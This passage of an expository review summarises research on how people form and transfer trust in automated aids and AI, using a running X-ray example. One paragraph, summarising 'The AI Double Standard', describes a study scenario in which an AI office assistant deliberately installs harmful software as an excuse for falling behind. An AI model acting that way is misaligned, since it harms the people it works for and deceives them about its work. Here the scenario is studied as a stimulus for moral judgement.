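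Another belief about machines in general is the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested it in *Machine Heuristic* (2019) by asking 160 people to book a flight with either a machine agent or a human one. People were more willing to give their credit card details to the machine. In Penn State's article on the experiment, Sundar says the type of agent made no difference to people who did not believe in the heuristic. Those who do believe in it may think that machines do not gossip or steal, and he warns that the people who run the machines can exploit this belief.

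Believing that a machine will keep a card number safe is different from believing that it will read an X-ray correctly, and some of people's ideas about machines are unfavourable. *Machine heuristic* (2024) reports three surveys of 1,129 people in total, which produced a seven-question scale for how strongly someone holds the heuristic. The surveys also identified six groups of words that people use for machines: expert, efficient, fair, complex, rigid and superfluous. A doctor might trust an aid less for unusual cases if a cue brings "rigid" to mind, and more if it brings "expert" to mind.

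### Whether people prefer a machine or a human expert

Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, found in three experiments with 823 people that participants started out trusting a human expert more than a machine. If they had believed that machines were nearly perfect, they should have trusted the machine more. Participants decided on loans, estimated the number of malignant cells in simulated X-rays or judged how reactive the containers in a chemical plant were. They received recommendations that the researchers described as coming from an AI, a decision support system or a human expert. The table shows their average trust ratings.

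| Task | Human expert | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-rays | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical plant | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

Half of the participants saw the adviser make one obvious error. They were equally forgiving of all three advisers, although the perfect automation schema predicts that such an error would damage trust in the machines more than trust in the human. Participants also underestimated every adviser's accuracy. In the X-ray task, they thought the adviser was right 77% of the time on average, when it was right 90% or 100% of the time.

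Rieger and colleagues suggest that expertise explains the difference from earlier research, in which the human adviser was not an expert. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues tested this in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* with an X-ray task, describing the same support as coming from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. People trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice. Trust fell after errors and recovered when the support stopped making them. Forgiveness again did not depend on how the adviser was described.

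The researchers conclude that people have an *imperfect* automation schema. That conclusion seems too strong, since people trusted the AI more than the human novice. They may have ranked the advisers by how much each was likely to know, with the AI somewhere in the middle.

Experiments on "pedigree", the expertise that a description gives an adviser, support this reading. In 2007, Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann asked people to judge advisers from written descriptions. People trusted a human expert more than an automated expert, but an automated novice more than a human novice. When people then worked with the advisers on a luggage-screening task, the same errors reduced reliance on the automated expert more than on the human expert, at least when the advisers were right only 70% of the time. The perfect automation schema predicts this pattern, so the evidence on forgiveness is mixed.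 In *Who's the real expert here?*, participants choosing a route for a military convoy had a human and an automated adviser at once. They favoured the human, and this reversed only when the gap in pedigree was very large.

The same distinction helps explain why people sometimes seem to prefer machines. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating quantities from pictures and predicting the popularity of songs, and the algorithm was mostly compared with the judgment of ordinary people. This "algorithm appreciation" weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Logg and colleagues measured trust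 before people had any evidence of errors, so their findings are compatible with the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found after people saw an algorithm err. The University of Georgia's *People may trust computers more than advice from humans* describes research showing that people rely more on algorithms as tasks become harder.

Preferences also depend on whether a person is making the decision or being assessed. Rieger and colleagues asked the participants in their 2022 study how willing they would be to have each adviser alone assess them. For loans, people preferred both machines to the human expert they had trusted more as a colleague (3.7 for the AI and 3.9 for the decision support system, compared with 2.8 for the human). The researchers suggest that loan applicants care more about impartiality. The preference for machines was less consistent in the other tasks. For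 X-rays, people preferred only the decision support system to the human.

Many hospitals and employers would use an aid together with a person, and this combination is a further category. Kares (2023), in *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, studied decisions about hiring and bonuses. People trusted fully automated decisions less than human ones, but trusted a combination of the two about as much as a human alone. When a shortlist contained mostly men, which might reflect bias, people reacted similarly regardless of who or what had produced it.

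These studies mostly measured stated trust, which may not match behaviour. In a study by Dzindolet and colleagues, students said they favoured machines but in practice underused them. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a survey about "AI" and "doctors" how its staff will use an aid with a particular label.

### What the aid is for, and who is judging it

People may also judge an aid by its field of use. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, Pak, Rovira and colleagues gave 146 people 16 short stories in which an automated device either worked or failed. The devices were used in consumer electronics, banking, transport and health. In one story, a rancher's weather radio warned him of a storm more than 500 miles away. Participants rated how much the character should trust the device on a scale from 1 to 7.

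| Group | Device worked | Device failed | Transport devices | Health devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 5.6 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Military cadets | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Older adults | 5.0 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 3.8 |

Students adjusted their ratings according to whether the device had worked. Older adults, whose average age was about 70, did not, but they trusted transport devices far more than health devices. Cadets rated devices by their function, regardless of whether they had worked or whether they were for transport or health. They gave 5.8 to devices that only provided information and 3.5 to devices that acted or decided for the user. So for two of the three groups, the kind of device mattered more than evidence about its performance.

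Pak and colleagues had expected people to trust familiar technology more. That fits the high ratings for consumer electronics, but transport also rated highly even though blind-spot alerts and automatic braking were still fairly new. The researchers suggest that people trusted the transport devices too much because they did not understand the devices' limits. The choice of devices may also explain the ratings, since only four represented each field. Someone who rates a failed pacemaker lower than a failed spell checker may be thinking about the consequences of the failure rather than about health technology in general.

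### Manner as a cue

An aid's manner can affect trust because people tend to apply the norms of human interaction to "intelligent machines", as Madhavan and Wiegmann observe in a paper comparing trust in people with trust in automation. In 2004, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller tested this with a flight simulation in which an aid helped people diagnose engine faults. A polite version warned users before interrupting, while a rude version interrupted without warning and pressed them to do things they were already doing. Politeness raised both trust and performance. People did about as well with a polite but less reliable aid as with a rude but more reliable one.

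Some of this benefit probably had nothing to do with trust, because fewer interruptions make a task easier. But a doctor might trust the X-ray aid more if its makers gave it a considerate manner, even if its labels were no more accurate. Manner is a weaker clue in software than in people, because a company can add it cheaply, and as easily to a bad aid as to a good one.

### Reputation, demonstrations and hearsay

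People also learn about an aid from others who have used it, or who have only heard about it. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, hearsay about an alarm system's reliability changed how often people responded to its alarms.

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, compared how reputation, a demonstration and people's own experience affect trust. They asked 110 people to imagine a 28-day safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Beforehand, participants read either enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews and watched a video in which the robot either prepared the food properly or failed. Each day, they chose between a jungle trip and a boring drive to a village where they could check on the cat. In the fourth week, the robot failed on three days in a row, and the cat died if the participant had not checked. The table shows trust on a scale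 from 0 to 10, with a dash where the groups did not differ significantly.

| Group | Before the safari | After week 1 | After week 3 | After the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reviews | 5.3 | – | – | 3.0 |
| Bad reviews | 4.7 | – | – | 3.9 |
| Successful demonstration | 6.5 | 7.6 | 8.2 | – |
| Failed demonstration | 3.5 | 6.8 | 7.3 | – |

The demonstration made a large difference at first, but most of that difference was gone after a week. The reviews mattered less and had no significant effect on how often people checked or how many cats died. Of the 110 cats, 64 died. Experience soon outweighed these first impressions, although participants had little of it. They saw whether the cat had eaten only when they checked, about eight times on average in the first three weeks, yet average trust rose from 5.0 to 7.8.

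A few reviews of an imaginary robot may not represent a real company's reputation well, and these reviews affected trust so little at first that the effect had little room to fade. Experience also doesn't always outweigh other cues. Ullrich and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot led people through a building and went the wrong way for half of them. Researchers then filled the building with smoke and set off a fire alarm. People followed the robot even if they had seen it fail, and even when they noticed it was going in the wrong direction. In an emergency, they may have given the robot's role as a guide more weight than its record.

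In the cat experiment, people who had read good reviews trusted the robot less after it failed than people who had read bad ones. They had expected more, so the failure may have disappointed them more. A good reputation can therefore raise trust before people use an aid but lower it if the aid fails.

### Names, metaphors and descriptions

Makers can shape what people expect of an aid by how they describe it. Psychologists have two competing theories about what happens when experience differs from those expectations. According to assimilation theory, people's perception of the aid shifts toward what they expected, so a flattering description improves their opinion of it. According to contrast theory, people judge the aid by the gap between expectation and experience, so the same description makes ordinary performance disappointing.

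Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested these theories by having people plan a holiday with a "bot". Some participants read that the bot was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and others that it was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive". Trained customer service workers actually typed the replies, without knowing which description each participant had read. In a separate study, people read one of these descriptions and rated how likely they were to try the bot, without using it. All ratings in the table are on a scale from 1 to 5.

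| Rating | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ease of use and usefulness | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Ease of use and usefulness after the chat | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Intention to keep using it after the chat | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Willingness to try it (separate study) | 1.5 | 3.0 |

A modest metaphor led people to rate the bot higher after using it, which supports contrast theory, but it also put people off trying the bot. In line with assimilation theory, however, people who expected a warm bot (the toddler or the professional) talked with it for about four minutes longer and were more willing to cooperate with it.

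In a second experiment with five metaphors, the benefit was largely limited to the lowest one, the toddler. Intention to keep using the bot averaged 4.4 for the toddler, but between 3.4 and 3.6 for the young student, the recent graduate and the trained professional. Participants who had read no metaphor thought afterwards that "recent graduate" described the bot best.

The modest metaphor worked because the bot was much better than a toddler. Khadpe and colleagues did not test a poor bot, which might have met low expectations without exceeding them. They also measured how much people liked the bot, not how closely their trust matched its ability. For an X-ray aid that is right on 90% of adult films, a toddler metaphor would be no better calibrated than an expert one. If the toddler metaphor kept doctors from trying the aid, they would never find out that it was better than they expected.

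Critics of the AI industry often worry about another kind of wording, which describes software as if it were human. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, invented 16 products in pairs, such as two tutoring apps. They wrote two descriptions of each product, one with humanlike terms such as "know", "choose" or "neurons" and one without. In two studies with 954 people in total, participants saw the humanlike description of one product in a pair and the plain description of the other. They then chose which product they would trust more, either for themselves or for users in general.

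When participants chose for themselves, they picked the humanlike description 51% of the time, not significantly different from half. They did prefer humanlike descriptions of personal assistants and recommender systems. They preferred the humanlike description of one legal product, JurisDecide, but the plain description of another, Judy. With so many comparisons, a few such preferences could arise by chance. Participants also had to choose one product in each pair even if they trusted neither, which may have hidden an overall effect on trust.

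Participants' comments showed that plain language can keep people from recognising AI. One participant chose an email assistant described as using "automatic pattern matching" instead of "artificial intelligence", and wrote that they would trust it with their data more than any AI. Another thought that a legal product was probably more accurate because it did not use neural networks, although the researchers had only removed the term from its description. Both had strong views about AI, but without the usual words they placed the products in a category they trusted more.

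### When a category is a good guide

Judging an aid by its category is sound if the aids in that category are similarly accurate and someone keeps them that way. A regulator's approval can meet this standard if the regulator tests every aid on the same kind of films, rejects the poor ones and withdraws approval when an aid gets worse. That is why approval could be as informative as over 100 films in the earlier example. A hospital role is also informative, because a radiologist who keeps making serious mistakes should lose the job. But nobody checks who uses the phrase "AI-powered", so the phrase is weak evidence of accuracy.

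The aid's category must also match the task. Approval for reading adults' X-rays is poor evidence that an aid reads children's X-rays well. A doctor who remembers only that the aid is "approved" has put it in too broad a category, so her trust lacks functional specificity.

An aid's reputation is better evidence when the reports behind it are independent. If five colleagues recommend the aid after each has checked it on 100 different films, their recommendations draw on 500 films. If all five are repeating what a salesperson told them, their agreement adds almost nothing to the salesperson's claim, although the doctor may find the recommendations equally convincing in both cases.

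Even a sound category can mislead people when conditions change. Suppose the hospital's scanner develops a fault that lowers the aid's accuracy on adult films to 60%. A doctor who gives approval its proper weight of 116 films, and learns the result of every new film, will typically need 47 films before her estimate of the aid's accuracy falls below her own accuracy of 80%. By then, the aid will have made about 19 errors, compared with about 9 if she had read the films herself. The weight she gives to approval kept her from abandoning a good aid after a bad morning, but it also delays her noticing the fault. She would do better to ask whether the films still resemble those the regulator used to test the aid.

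Ullrich and colleagues discuss a similar problem with Tesla's driver assistance system. The company designed it to help with steering and speed while the driver stayed ready to take over, but called it "Autopilot". After a crash in China, the driver said that Tesla's promotion had led him to think he was buying a self-driving car, and other customers reported that salespeople had taken their hands off the wheel to show what the car could do. In Florida in 2016, a Tesla hit a truck turning across its path, probably because the cameras could not distinguish the white trailer from the sky. Many uneventful miles on the motorway would have seemed to confirm a driver's judgment that the car belonged in the category "self-driving", because on those miles it behaved just as a self-driving car would.

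## How trust carries over between tasks and systems

People often judge a new aid, or a new use of an old one, by their experience of something similar. Suppose a doctor has used the X-ray aid on chest films for a year when the company adds a function for finding broken bones. She will have expectations of the new function before it has labelled a film. Carrying trust or distrust from one task, version or system to another is called trust transfer. Marketing and e-commerce researchers developed the theory, as Sun, Liu and colleagues explain in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), and others have applied it to AI. On this view, people used to relying on search engines or smartphones may extend some of that trust to a chatbot they have never tried.

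### One assistant, several tasks

Someone may use the same chatbot to correct an essay and then to plan a holiday, although it may be much better at one than the other. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied how people carry beliefs about an assistant from one task to the next. They gave 240 people a simulated assistant for three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. They scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each person completed ten trials of each task, in a random order. On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, and then saw the correct answer. They also repeatedly estimated the chance that the assistant's next answer would be right.

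People's estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was about 3 points higher in the main analysis and 4 in a simpler one. Some people are more optimistic about machines in general, which could produce this pattern without any carry-over. However, the assistant's real accuracy on the previous task, which depended on the random order, also predicted the next starting estimate. Accuracy no longer predicted it once the analysis included what people had come to believe, so experience seems to have carried over through their beliefs.

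Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of trust between tasks as the rational standard. That is right for their experiment, because a script set the assistant's accuracy on each task separately, but participants could not know this. If assistants that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, a record on grammar is some evidence about travel planning. Carrying over 3 points in 10 could therefore be a sensible guess about assistants in general, even though it was wrong for this one.

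Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only 52% as far as an ideal learner with the same initial belief would have. At the start of a task, the researchers asked participants what they would believe if the next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. The replies showed how much weight each person gave to their initial belief, which the researchers used to calculate how far an ideal learner would move after each result (by Beta-Binomial updating). Noise in the replies would also lower the 52% figure, so people may have learned somewhat faster than it suggests.

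Trust carried over from one task lasts longer when people learn slowly about the new one. Suppose two doctors each read 80% of bone films correctly, and an aid's new bone function is right on only 70%. One doctor expects 90% accuracy from the aid's chest function and the other expects 70%. If 3 of every 10 points of that difference carry over, their first estimates for the bone function might be 83% and 77%, so only the more optimistic doctor uses it. If her estimate counts as much as ten films of evidence, an ideal learner in her place would typically stop using the function after four films. If she learns at half that rate, she would need eight.

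People also let the assistant answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in themselves, which is consistent with Gao and Lee's comparison of trust with self-confidence. People who were generally more willing to trust automation started with higher estimates of the assistant's accuracy, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point scale of willingness.

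Trust carries over more between similar tasks. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, asked 32 people to rate from 1 to 7 how much they trusted a household robot, and a simulated self-driving car, to do various tasks. Participants then watched the machine succeed twice or fail twice, and rated their trust again. For the household robot, their trust in it to do a task they had not watched differed from their trust in it to do the watched task by 0.3 points on average when both tasks were of the same kind, such as picking up objects. The difference was 1.8 points when one task was picking up an object and the other was moving around a room.

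Success also transferred better to easier tasks than to harder ones. After people saw the car succeed at a task, the gap between their trust in it for that task and for an easier one was 1.25 points. For a harder task, the gap was 2.43 points. Failure seemed to transfer better to harder tasks, but that result was not statistically significant.

These findings led Soh and colleagues to model trust as a function that gives each task its own level. The model places tasks in an imaginary space, using the words that describe them, so that similar tasks lie close together. In simplified form, the similarity of two tasks at a distance d is

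k = e^(−d²)

After a first success or failure, a person's underlying trust for another task changes k times as much as their trust for the task they watched. Suppose chest films of adults and of teenagers are 0.5 apart, while chest films and bone films are 1.5 apart. After a failure on an adult's chest film, underlying trust then falls 78% as much for teenagers' chest films as for adults', and 11% as much for bone films. Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't explain on its own why success transfers better to easier tasks. One version of the model therefore gives each task its own starting level of trust, which is lower for tasks that seem hard.

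This model and two related ones predicted trust in unseen tasks better than earlier models that gave the whole machine a single trust value. A general trust questionnaire was similarly limited, as its scores correlated at 0.93 or more with trust in tasks like the ones people had watched, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in other kinds of tasks. A hospital that asks doctors how much they trust "the aid" could therefore learn little about how they will treat its newest function.

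### Judging a machine by what people find hard

Task difficulty is usually a good guide when people judge each other's ability. A student who can solve a hard equation can presumably add fractions, and one who cannot add fractions will probably fail at equations. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) calls this the ability model. In this model, each agent has a level of ability and each task a level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy.

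For example, suppose a strong agent solves 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while a weak agent solves 70% and 20%. An observer who thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak expects it to solve 40% of hard tasks. The table shows what the observer should believe after seeing one result.

| Result | Chance that the agent is strong | Expected success on the next hard task |
|---|---|---|
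| Fails an easy task | 14% | 26% |
| Fails a hard task | 33% | 33% |
| Solves an easy task | 58% | 43% |
| Solves a hard task | 75% | 50% |

The strong agent fails an easy task 5% of the time and the weak one 30%, so 5 in every 35 such failures, or about 14%, come from the strong agent.

This reasoning can mislead people about a machine that finds different things hard. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people engage in "human projection", which they write as

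perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for AI

If λ is 0, the person sees which tasks are hard for the machine, and if λ is 1, the person assumes they are the same tasks that people find hard.

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person they recruited. They measured a problem's difficulty by the percentage of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT failed about one problem in five whether people found the problems easy or hard.

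They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on some of these problems, and another 222 to predict a randomly chosen person's. For each 10-point increase in difficulty, predicted success fell by 6.5 points for the person and by 3.2 points for ChatGPT. On average, people expected ChatGPT to get 80% right, which was close to its actual success rate, but they expected too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

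People may have expected a smaller fall for ChatGPT because they only partly believed that problems hard for humans are also hard for it, or because they thought machines were better at mathematics in general. People who were especially optimistic about human test-takers also expected a smaller decline, of 3.5 points, which supports the second explanation.

Participants also learned from single results as the ability model predicts. They saw whether ChatGPT had solved one problem and then revised their prediction for another. For each 10 points of difficulty in the first problem, their prediction rose about 1.6 points more after a success and fell about 0.8 points less after a failure. But a problem's difficulty for humans did not predict ChatGPT's performance, so participants should have learned no more from a failure on an easy problem than from one on a hard problem.

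ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and later ones would probably solve nearly all of these school problems. But people predicted its performance from how hard the problems were for humans, which was irrelevant to how well it did. That finding still matters wherever newer models have trouble with different tasks than people do. People may also project their own choices onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, a 2025 laboratory experiment, participants did this about as strongly as they did with other people, but they predicted other people's choices substantially more accurately.

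### What projection does to use

People who judge humans and machines by a single level of ability tend to use a machine for everything or for nothing. If it beats humans at one task, they infer that it has more ability and should beat humans at other tasks too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, if projection is complete, using AI for only one of two tasks is never a stable choice, even when it is the best one. Using no AI is always stable, because people who never use it see no evidence that could change their minds.

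In one experiment, participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to a human or an AI and saw whether the chosen solver got each one right. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants then chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

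The researchers presented the AI to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. They presented it to the other 58 as a "black box" and described it without human terms. The table shows what participants chose at the end.

| Final choice | "Morgan" | "Black box" |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both kinds of problem | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (best) | 55% | 73% |

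The humanlike presentation made overuse more common, as Dreyfuss and Raux had predicted. It also raised people's initial expectations of the AI, but those higher expectations explained little of the increase in overuse. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced overuse but did not increase the share who made the best choice. The researchers thought those participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so in the later sample they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school".

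Even with "Morgan", most people made the best choice, so either projection was far from complete or 60 results were enough to overcome it. Overusing the AI also did little harm here. Using it for all 20 problems would give 13.2 right answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy and 10.1 for using humans throughout. Overuse would do more harm in a hospital where the aid was much worse than doctors at reading films that doctors found easy.

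Dreyfuss and Raux tested projection in a field experiment, using real errors by Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to a stored, human-checked answer, so most of its errors are good answers to the wrong question. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers and then two useless ones. Some parents saw errors that a reasonable person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat in reply to a question about which brand to buy. Others saw equally useless answers that were further from the question, such as a recommendation of baby food brands.

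The stranger errors reduced parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more and their trust by 75% more. When parents could choose a link to either the chatbot or a list of articles, 39% of those who had seen strange errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. Those percentages represent about 6 and 15 people, so the effect on use is less certain than the effect on trust.

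Dreyfuss and Raux argue that these parents read too much into the strangeness of Dewey's errors, since Dewey was accurate overall. The experiment shows that parents reacted to the strangeness, but not that they were wrong to do so. A chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food may match questions badly in other ways too. Settling this would require comparing many chatbots to see whether those with stranger errors are less accurate.

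### Which questions people connect

People who try out a language model see its answers to a few questions and have to guess how well it will answer others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan call the way people make this guess the "human generalization function". For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), they collected 18,972 examples of people generalizing in this way, across 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then change their estimate.

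For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. To find the pairs that did affect people's beliefs, the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict them from the text of the questions. BERT's success shows that people generalise in consistent ways. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people link subjects that seem to need the same ability, so an answer about mathematics changes what they expect in physics but not in literature.

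This seems to conflict with the carry-over that Biswas and colleagues found between grammar, travel and pictures, but the experiments differ in how much people saw. A single answer from an unnamed model may not noticeably change anyone's view of an unrelated subject, while ten trials with an assistant can leave people with a general impression of it.

Generalising badly can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues measure a model's performance in use as

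Σ h(x) · t(x)

where h(x) is the share of its use that goes to question x, and t(x) is 1 if it answers that question correctly and 0 if it does not. People choose h(x), and their choice depends on what they believe about the model.

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a better one can also do advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. A user correctly trusts the weaker model only with arithmetic, gives it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. Impressed by the better model's advanced calculus, the user gives it the same 100 questions plus 50 on basic calculus and 50 on advanced calculus. It gets 150 of the 200 right, so its accuracy in use is 75%, compared with 100% for the weaker model. The user is worse off with the better model if each wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, because the 50 errors then outweigh the 50 extra right answers.

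Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern. Larger models fitted people's expectations better when mistakes did little harm. When mistakes did serious harm, larger models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people became overconfident about them after seeing a few answers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking may have changed, but the problem remains for any model with gaps that users do not expect. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if it answers one question well and then fails on another that looks much like it.

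### When one system's failure counts against another

Distrust can also spread to systems that people have never used. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, mostly about government services, with 3,724 people. One real case behind the research was an automated system in Arkansas that wrongly cut disabled people's hours of care. Participants read about a failure by an algorithm or by a human official, then judged how likely a different algorithm or official was to fail. They generalised the failure more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another.

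Longoni and colleagues suggest this happens because people tend to think that members of groups they do not belong to are all alike, and they regard algorithms as such a group. Participants rated how far they belonged to the same group as various agents on a seven-point scale, giving algorithms an average of 1.9 and humans 5.3. Two tests supported the explanation. In one, the researchers measured how alike people thought the members of each group were, and in the other, they drew attention to differences within the groups.

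In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report four experiments in which people generalised more from AI errors than from comparable human errors. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. The two explanations are compatible, since someone who thinks machines cannot change may also think they remain similar to one another.

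There is some evidence that distrust also spreads through direct experience. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) proposed that seeing one algorithm perform poorly could make people less willing to use unrelated ones by lowering their belief in what humans and AI can achieve together. Biswas and colleagues report that the paper's experiment supported this, with people less willing to use other algorithms after one had performed poorly.

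Moral judgements spread in a similar way, although how AIs compare with humans depends on the group. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), people read about an office assistant that deliberately installed harmful software as an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the first study, with 720 people, the assistant was an unnamed chatbot or human. The chatbot's behaviour lowered people's opinion of chatbot assistants in general about as much as the human's behaviour lowered their opinion of human assistants.

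In another study, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants judged "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general". This time, Ezal's behaviour damaged opinions of AIs but not of humans. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. But people know much less about AIs than about humans, so one bad example should change their view of AIs more, even if they apply the same standard to both.

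It may also be reasonable to generalise more between machines than between people. If two hospitals run the same version of an X-ray aid, both copies will normally misread the same films, whereas two radiologists may well disagree. Aids from different companies may still share training data or an underlying model. Longoni and colleagues reply that government agencies build their own systems or buy them from various suppliers, so the systems are unlikely to be similar. Whether distrust of one aid should spread to another therefore depends on what the two have in common, which a news report about a failure may not mention.

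### When distrust stays with one component

Operators of simulated plants have been better at limiting their distrust to the faulty equipment. In Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant, operators' distrust of the faulty controller did not spread to the others. Muir and Moray found that when one function of a pump was faulty, operators also lost trust in another function of the same pump, but not in separate equipment.

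In 2010, David Keller and Stephen Rice named two ways people might trust several aids at once. With component-specific trust, a person has a separate level of trust for each aid, while with system-wide trust, they treat the aids as one system and trust them all alike. Participants in their simulated flight task had to follow a moving target while watching several gauges, each with its own aid. People treated a perfectly reliable aid much as they treated an unreliable one beside it, which fits system-wide trust.

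One likely reason for the difference is how much people knew about the aid that had not failed. Operators in Lee and Moray's plant had watched each controller work many times, while Longoni and colleagues' participants knew little about the other algorithm except that it was an algorithm. Suppose a failure by one aid counts as half a failure by the other. Someone who starts with Beta(8, 2) for the other aid will lower their estimate from 80% to 76%. Someone who has seen it succeed 45 times in 50 will lower theirs only from 90% to 89%.

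This cannot explain Keller and Rice's result, since their participants could watch both aids. Workload might explain it, because keeping a separate record for each aid takes attention and these participants were busy with the moving target. Plant operators could also see that a pump and a heater did different jobs and could fail for different reasons, while aids that all monitor gauges look like parts of one system. That would fit Muir and Moray's finding that distrust spread within a pump but not beyond it. But these experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which explanation is right.

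The same reasoning suggests that chatbots encourage system-wide trust. A chatbot may use different software to search the web, do arithmetic and read images, but the user sees one name and one window. A user who notices an arithmetic error has no obvious component to attribute it to.

### From an old version to a new one

After an update, people who have used an aid for a long time may know the old version better than the current one. Suppose a doctor has seen an X-ray aid read 390 of 500 adult films correctly, or 78%. She is right on 80%, so she reads the films herself. The company then releases a version that is right on 90%. If she adds its results to the old record, she will typically need just over 100 films before her estimate of its accuracy passes 80%, and she will make about 10 more errors on those films than if she had used the new version at once. If she gives the old record the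 weight of only ten films, she will need about three.

Discounting the old record is risky too, because an update can make an aid worse at some things. Ideally, she would discount it most for the kinds of films the update affected, but she may not know which ones. Her trust needs temporal specificity to change when the aid does, and functional specificity to change most for the affected films.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how beliefs about a model's version affect people who use it. They gave each of 162 people one of six language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5 or one of three generations of Claude. An introductory page named a model and rated its abilities. This was the model they had for a third of the participants, and a newer or older one from the same family for the rest. Everyone then used their assigned model to recreate a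 picture, write a job-related message and invent funny acronyms.

Before using the model, people who thought it was newer than it was rated its intelligence at 5.5 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who thought it was older rated it at 4.8. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close. Yet the quality of people's work depended only on which model they actually had.

People's ratings of the model improved if it met their expectations and if they grew more confident in using it, but how well they did on the tasks did not predict the change. People who used chatbots often were just as susceptible to the descriptions as those who used them less.

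People's beliefs about the version also affected how they worked, mainly on the acronyms. Those who thought they had a newer model sent more messages, kept them shorter, and submitted text closer to the model's own wording (a similarity of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for those who thought they had an older model). Morabito and colleagues think people with high expectations kept asking for something the model could not deliver, while those with low expectations did more of the creative work themselves.

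This is the closest direct evidence on how people judge successive versions, but it concerns what people read about a version rather than their experience of using it. Memories of an old model's mistakes might last longer than the effect of an introductory page. The ratings covered usefulness, ease of use and intelligence, and someone can think a model intelligent without trusting it on a particular question.

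The ability model predicts that when an aid improves over several versions, people will start using it too late and then use it for too many tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this in an extension of their theory, and a simplified example shows why. Suppose a doctor at another hospital reads 100 adult and 100 children's films with each version of the aid. On her own, she gets 80% of each kind right. She can see the aid's labels without relying on them. She judges the aid by its average accuracy and uses it for all the films once that average passes 80%.

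| Version | Accuracy on adults | Accuracy on children | What she does | Her errors | Fewest possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | Ignores it | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 90% | 60% | Ignores it | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 96% | 70% | Uses it for all films | 34 | 24 |
| 4 | 98% | 85% | Uses it for all films | 17 | 17 |

The last column assumes that she follows or ignores the aid for each kind of film, depending on which gives fewer errors. With version 2, she doesn't use the aid on adult films, where it would reduce her errors, because it is still poor on children's films. With version 3, she uses it on children's films too because its results on adult films are excellent, even though she still reads children's films better than it does.

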